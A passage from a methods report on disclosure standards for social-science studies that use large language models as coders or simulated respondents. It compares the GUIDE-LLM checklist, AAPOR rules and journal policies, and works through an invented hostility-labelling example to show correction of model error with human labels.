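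A frozen model can also become less accurate as language changes. New slurs and slogans appear after its training ends, and a word that was an insult in 2026 may be harmless a few years later. If researchers used the same frozen model on new posts each year, part of any trend they found could come from changes in vocabulary. An updated model might understand the new posts better, but its results would no longer be comparable with those from earlier years.

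Human labels help with both problems. If people code a random sample of the posts every year, the researcher can correct each year's estimate separately, whether or not the model has changed. The withdrawal of a model also becomes less serious, because a later team can use any model with the original random sample of human labels, and after correction its estimate should agree with the first one to within sampling error.

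## Disclosure standards: the GUIDE-LLM checklist and what it leaves out

A later team can repeat a study or correct its estimate only if the original researchers reported which model they used and what they did with its output. The audit by Desai and colleagues showed that many researchers omit these details.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026) introduces GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist meant to improve disclosure. Researchers fill it in and attach it to their paper.

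### How 80 experts chose the items

Feuerriegel and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts judge a list independently, the organisers revise it and the experts judge it again. A core team of ten researchers drafted 29 items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). Only one item, on environmental impact, had a negative average. The team dropped it and merged several others, which left 22.

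In the second round, 80 experts voted on whether to include each item, and 14 items got the required majority of more than two-thirds. The table gives the share of experts who voted to include each one.

| Group | What researchers report |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the model did (98%); how closely people supervised it (74%) |
| Model and system | Exact name, version and access date (100%); access route, such as a website or a programming interface (85%); settings, such as temperature (94%); customisation (84%); memory of earlier sessions (79%) |
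| Prompts | Exact prompts (99%); system-wide instructions (88%) |
| Data and privacy | Handling of personal or sensitive data (75%) |
| Validation and interpretation | Whether and how people checked the output (85%); how the researchers turned replies into data (78%) |
| Reproducibility | Shared code (85%) |
| Competing interests | Funding from AI companies and other ties to them (73%) |

The other eight items became optional. They include possible bias in the model (60 per cent), leakage of test material into the training data (56 per cent), the reasons for choosing the model (54 per cent) and comparison with other models or methods (49 per cent). Sharing conversation transcripts missed the threshold by one vote.

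Several experts told Feuerriegel and colleagues informally that they had voted against items they valued because those items would not apply to every study, so a low vote did not necessarily mean that voters thought an item unimportant. Experts could not abstain, so those with no firm view still had to accept or reject each item. The core team voted too, and 68 of the 80 voters worked in North America or Europe. These limitations do not cast doubt on including the exact model version, which every expert wanted, but a slightly different panel could have decided differently on items near the threshold.

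### How a completed checklist can miss a bias

GUIDE-LLM deals well with some of the problems in earlier sections. When researchers report the exact model version, readers can tell which of the several models under one product name was the instrument. The full form, *GUIDE-LLM* version 1.1, also covers details that few researchers would think to mention, such as how much reasoning the model did and whether the host stored its parameters at reduced numerical precision. Researchers should also report whether they revised a prompt after seeing results.

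But a version name does not describe the model's post-training. The form mentions RLHF and DPO only under customisation, next to web search and fine-tuning, as things researchers may have added to a model. The first tick-box in that section is "Base model". A researcher who used an unmodified commercial assistant could easily tick it to mean "no customisation", although the assistant had been through every stage of post-training. A reader looking for studies of true base models would then find studies of post-trained assistants.

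Researchers can answer "No" to the validation item and still complete the form. If they answer "Yes", they describe who checked the output, how they chose the cases and how well the coders agreed. They don't have to report error rates for each group in the analysis, so readers may not see that those rates differ between groups.

GUIDE-LLM covers refusals under post-processing, where researchers explain how they handled empty or malformed replies and whether they excluded any data. These explanations would fill a gap that Desai and colleagues found. But no core item covers the refusal rate in each group.

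No core item covers testing a second model either. In the re-run study of Russian television, two models reversed the original result, and a researcher who had used only one of them could have completed all 14 items without discovering the problem. Two of the optional items are more relevant. One covers whether the model might perform differently across groups, and the other covers what is known about its training objective, but neither mentions comparing the model with a base model.

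The experts had a reasonable motive for leaving these items out, because not every study needs them. A refusal rate by party, for example, is irrelevant to a study that used a model to transcribe interviews. But that is a reason to require more disclosure from some studies than from others, which a single minimum list cannot do.

### Proposals that test other models and prompts

Several other proposals cover the choices that GUIDE-LLM leaves optional. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model, prompt and settings in advance, which would stop researchers from trying many combinations and reporting only the one that gives the result they want. But a registered model can still be a poor one, and many of the false positives in their study arose without selective reporting.

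Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to publish their codebooks, training data and trained models as well as their code and prompts. They also propose a standard script for prompts, which starts with the model's role and the context of the task, so that fewer arbitrary wording choices affect the measurement.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, treat a model as one coder among many. In their demonstrations, small choices such as the wording of a prompt or the model moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Their protocol therefore has researchers decide in advance on a number of prompts (P), repeated samples (S) and models (M), and on a rule for combining the labels. Each text then receives

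P × S × M labels

Three of each gives 27 labels per text, or just over a million for 40,000 posts. Combining the labels reduces the influence of any one prompt or model. Camuffo and colleagues leave the remaining bias to be corrected with human labels.

GUIDE-LLM also advises against using models for culturally sensitive coding, or for concepts on which experts really disagree. Taken literally, this would rule out using models in much of the research on hate speech. That seems too strict, since researchers can report how much the ambiguous texts could change the result.

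A specification curve plots the estimates from every defensible combination of analysis choices, sorted from lowest to highest. Four prompts, three models and two temperatures give 24 estimates. If 23 are positive, the direction of the effect hardly depends on these choices. If 13 are positive and 11 negative, readers who saw only one estimate would learn very little about the direction of the effect.

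In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied this method to simulated respondents. They listed 2,592 combinations of choices across six models and ran 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies survey. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans had the same direction in 95 per cent of specifications on two questions and 83 per cent on the third. On gun control, question framing explained 16 per cent of the variance in the answers and the choice of model explained 6.5 per cent. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

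On the well-posed questions, however, the simulated gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times the human one, close to the doubling that Grief-Albert and colleagues found in post-trained models on the Pew questions. Crainic and colleagues did not isolate post-training, but their result shows that nearly every model and prompt in a specification curve can give the same direction while the typical estimate is almost twice as large as the human one. Readers could not detect that error from the curve without the human survey.

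McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* that psychologists should prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. A researcher who still prefers a commercial model could run an open one alongside it as a baseline. If the open model's developer has also released its base version, the researcher can compare the base and post-trained versions on the study's own data.

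### What journals and survey associations now require

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. Under the new code, model-generated answers do not come from "participants", and researchers should not call a collection of them a "poll" or a "survey". Researchers who use AI to collect or process data must state what it did and how they validated it. For automated coding, they must name the platform and its parameters, but the code does not mention the model version.

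A month earlier, an AAPOR task force had gone further in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), which divides disclosures into a required and an enhanced level. The enhanced level covers the model version, prompts, settings, known biases and reasons for choosing the model, and the task force urges journals to make it a condition of publication. The required level is undemanding. The sample statement for a simulated study of 500 responses has spaces for a product's name and a link to its documentation, but none for a model version.

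The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) updated its *AI Accountability and Transparency Policy for Authors* in August 2026. Authors must name every AI tool, and for uses that shaped the research they must also describe the task and the degree of human oversight. Editors can decline a paper if its authors fail to disclose.

| Standard | Model version | Human checks | Reasons for choosing the model | Possible bias |
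|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE-LLM | Core | Core, but "No" is a valid answer | Optional | Optional |
| AAPOR code | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned | General statement of limitations |
| AAPOR task force | Enhanced | Required | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| AJPS | "When available" | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of the four includes a comparison with a base model or refusal rates by group.

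Other journals rely mainly on general rules about reproducibility. The *American Political Science Review*'s *Guidelines for Reproducibility* cover code, raw data, random seeds and software versions, but include nothing specific to language models. If the data take a long time to process, authors must include a dataset ready for analysis. An editor can therefore reproduce every table from saved labels without rerunning the model, and biased labels will pass the check. The methods journal *Political Analysis* requires full reproducibility in its *Replication Guidelines* (2025), but warns authors that it may be unable to complete its check when an analysis depends on a company's API.

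*Psychological Science* has the strictest rule, though only for one special issue. Its general *Submission Guidelines* (2026) require authors to disclose any use of AI and to share data, materials and scripts, which editors then test. The *Special Issue Call for Submissions* on language models also requires a fully reproducible pipeline and excludes work that relies on "black box commercial offerings". This would exclude most of the studies that Desai and colleagues audited, but it would still allow studies that use a biased open model.

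### A proposed standard in three levels

The standard below is this report's synthesis, and no journal or association has adopted it. Most items come from the proposals above, and this report adds the refusal rate by group and the matched pair to address post-training. Each level includes the ones before it.

**Every study reports:**

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, access route and dates | One product name can cover versions with different post-training |
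| Whether the model is a base or a post-trained model, and whether a base version is public | Readers learn whether anyone could isolate the effect of post-training |
| Full prompt, system instructions and settings | Changing any of these changes the instrument |
| Rule for turning replies into data, with the number of refusals and other unusable replies | Unusable replies are missing data |
| Number of models and prompts tried, and when the researchers made their final choice | Readers can judge the risk of selective reporting |
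| Raw outputs, saved in a public archive where privacy allows | The provider may withdraw the model |

**If the model's output is a main variable, the study adds:**

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt and settings registered before the analysis | Researchers can't choose them for the result they give |
| Rates of missed cases and false alarms in each group compared, from a random sample that people have coded | Overall accuracy can hide differential error |
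| Agreement among the human coders | Low agreement suggests an unclear codebook |
| Main estimate before and after correction with the human labels | Readers see how much the model's errors changed the finding |
| Main estimate with two models from other developers and with a second prompt | A result that changes sign is fragile |

**If the topic is sensitive or the model simulates people, the study adds:**

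| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate in each group, with the lowest and highest results the refused cases allow | Refusals can create or hide a difference |
| Results from a matched pair of open models on the human-coded sample | Only a matched pair isolates post-training |
| For simulated people, the number of human respondents and a comparison of averages, spread and group differences with human answers | A simulation can get the average right and the spread wrong |

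### The standard filled in for an invented study

Suppose a team wants to know whether posts on a social network became more hostile after an election. It collects 20,000 posts from the month before and 20,000 from the month after, and uses a fictional commercial model, Heron 2, to label each one as hostile or not.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, version of 14 September 2026, through the company's programming interface, 10 to 12 November; post-trained, with no public base version |
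| Prompt and settings | Full text in the appendix, including the codebook's definition of hostility; no system instructions; temperature 0 |
| Rule for replies | 1 = hostile, 0 = not hostile; 1,000 refusals, not asked again; no other unusable replies |
| Choices tried | Two models and three prompts, on 300 posts from the previous year; final choice registered before coding began |
| Raw outputs | In a public archive, with usernames removed |
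| Human coding | 1,000 random posts from each month, two coders, α = 0.71, disagreements settled by discussion |
| Errors before the election | Missed 20% of hostile posts, flagged 9% of harmless ones |
| Errors after the election | Missed 23% of hostile posts, flagged 15% of harmless ones |
| Uncorrected result | Rise from 23.2% to 29.7%, or 6.5 points (95% interval 5.6 to 7.3) |
| Corrected result | Rise from 20% to 22%, or 2 points (95% interval about −1 to 5) |
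| Other models and prompt | Uncorrected rises of 1.8 and 7.9 points with two other models and 5.9 with a second prompt; corrected rises of 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Refusals | 1% before the election, 4% after; uncorrected rise between 4.5 and 9.5 points, depending on the refused posts |
| Matched pair | False alarms rose from 12% to 13% with an open base model and from 10% to 16% with its post-trained version |

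To correct the result, the team first counts the refused posts as not hostile, which puts the model's figures at 23 per cent before the election and 28.5 per cent after it. In the human-coded sample from before the election, the model missed 40 hostile posts and wrongly flagged 70 harmless ones, so it counted 30 too many in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. In the sample from after the election, it missed 50 and wrongly flagged 115, so it counted 6.5 points too many. Subtracting these overcounts leaves 20 and 22 per cent.

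Most of the apparent rise in hostility came from the model. Perhaps it classified posts about fraud and recounts as hostile even when they attacked nobody. The data are still compatible with a real rise of up to 5 points, or with a small fall.

If the same team had completed only the core items of GUIDE-LLM, it could have accurately reported that its labels agreed with the human ones for 86 per cent of the 2,000 posts and that hostility rose by 6.5 points. The form would not have required the team to split the errors by month.

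In the open model's matched pair, the extra false alarms after the election appeared almost entirely in the post-trained version, so post-training probably made that model more sensitive to the new vocabulary. Heron 2 may have the same problem, but the team can't test this because the company has not released a base version.

### Cost, box-ticking and secrecy

Human coding takes the most labour. At 30 seconds per post, two people who each code 2,000 posts need about 33 hours in total. With 200 posts from each month they would need less than 7, but the 95 per cent interval for the corrected rise would extend about 7 points either way. A team that can't code more should probably publish the wide interval, because the narrow one around 6.5 points is wrong. The matched pair takes less labour but requires someone who can run open models. Under the three levels, a study in which the model does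 only a minor job needs neither.

Authors can also fill in any form without thinking. Experts raised this worry repeatedly while GUIDE-LLM was being developed, and it is one reason the list is short. Feuerriegel and colleagues reply that, in their experience as supervisors and reviewers, authors often omit even the model version and the prompt, so a reminder is useful. *How to use GUIDE-LLM*, the accompanying guide, recommends filling in the form during the research, when the details are easy to record. Asking for numbers also helps, because an author can tick "Yes" beside "human validation" after glancing at twenty outputs but can't report a false alarm rate for each group unless someone has coded the texts.

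GUIDE-LLM is too new for anyone to know whether it improves reporting. Repeating the audit by Desai and colleagues on papers from 2027 would be a good test, especially for refusals and rules for reading the output, which authors used to report least.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, because researchers cannot describe the instructions a company gave its raters if the company has never published them. Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers to state what is unknown and why, and to link to whatever the provider has released. Such disclosure is honest but not very informative. A team can still measure the model's error rates without the company's help.

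Disclosing a bias also does not remove it, and a long, careful form may even make a wrong estimate look more trustworthy. If the team in the example had disclosed only that Heron 2 flags more harmless posts after an election, readers would have known that 6.5 points was probably too high, but not whether the true figure was 5 points or zero. The standard therefore includes the corrected estimate as well as the error rates.
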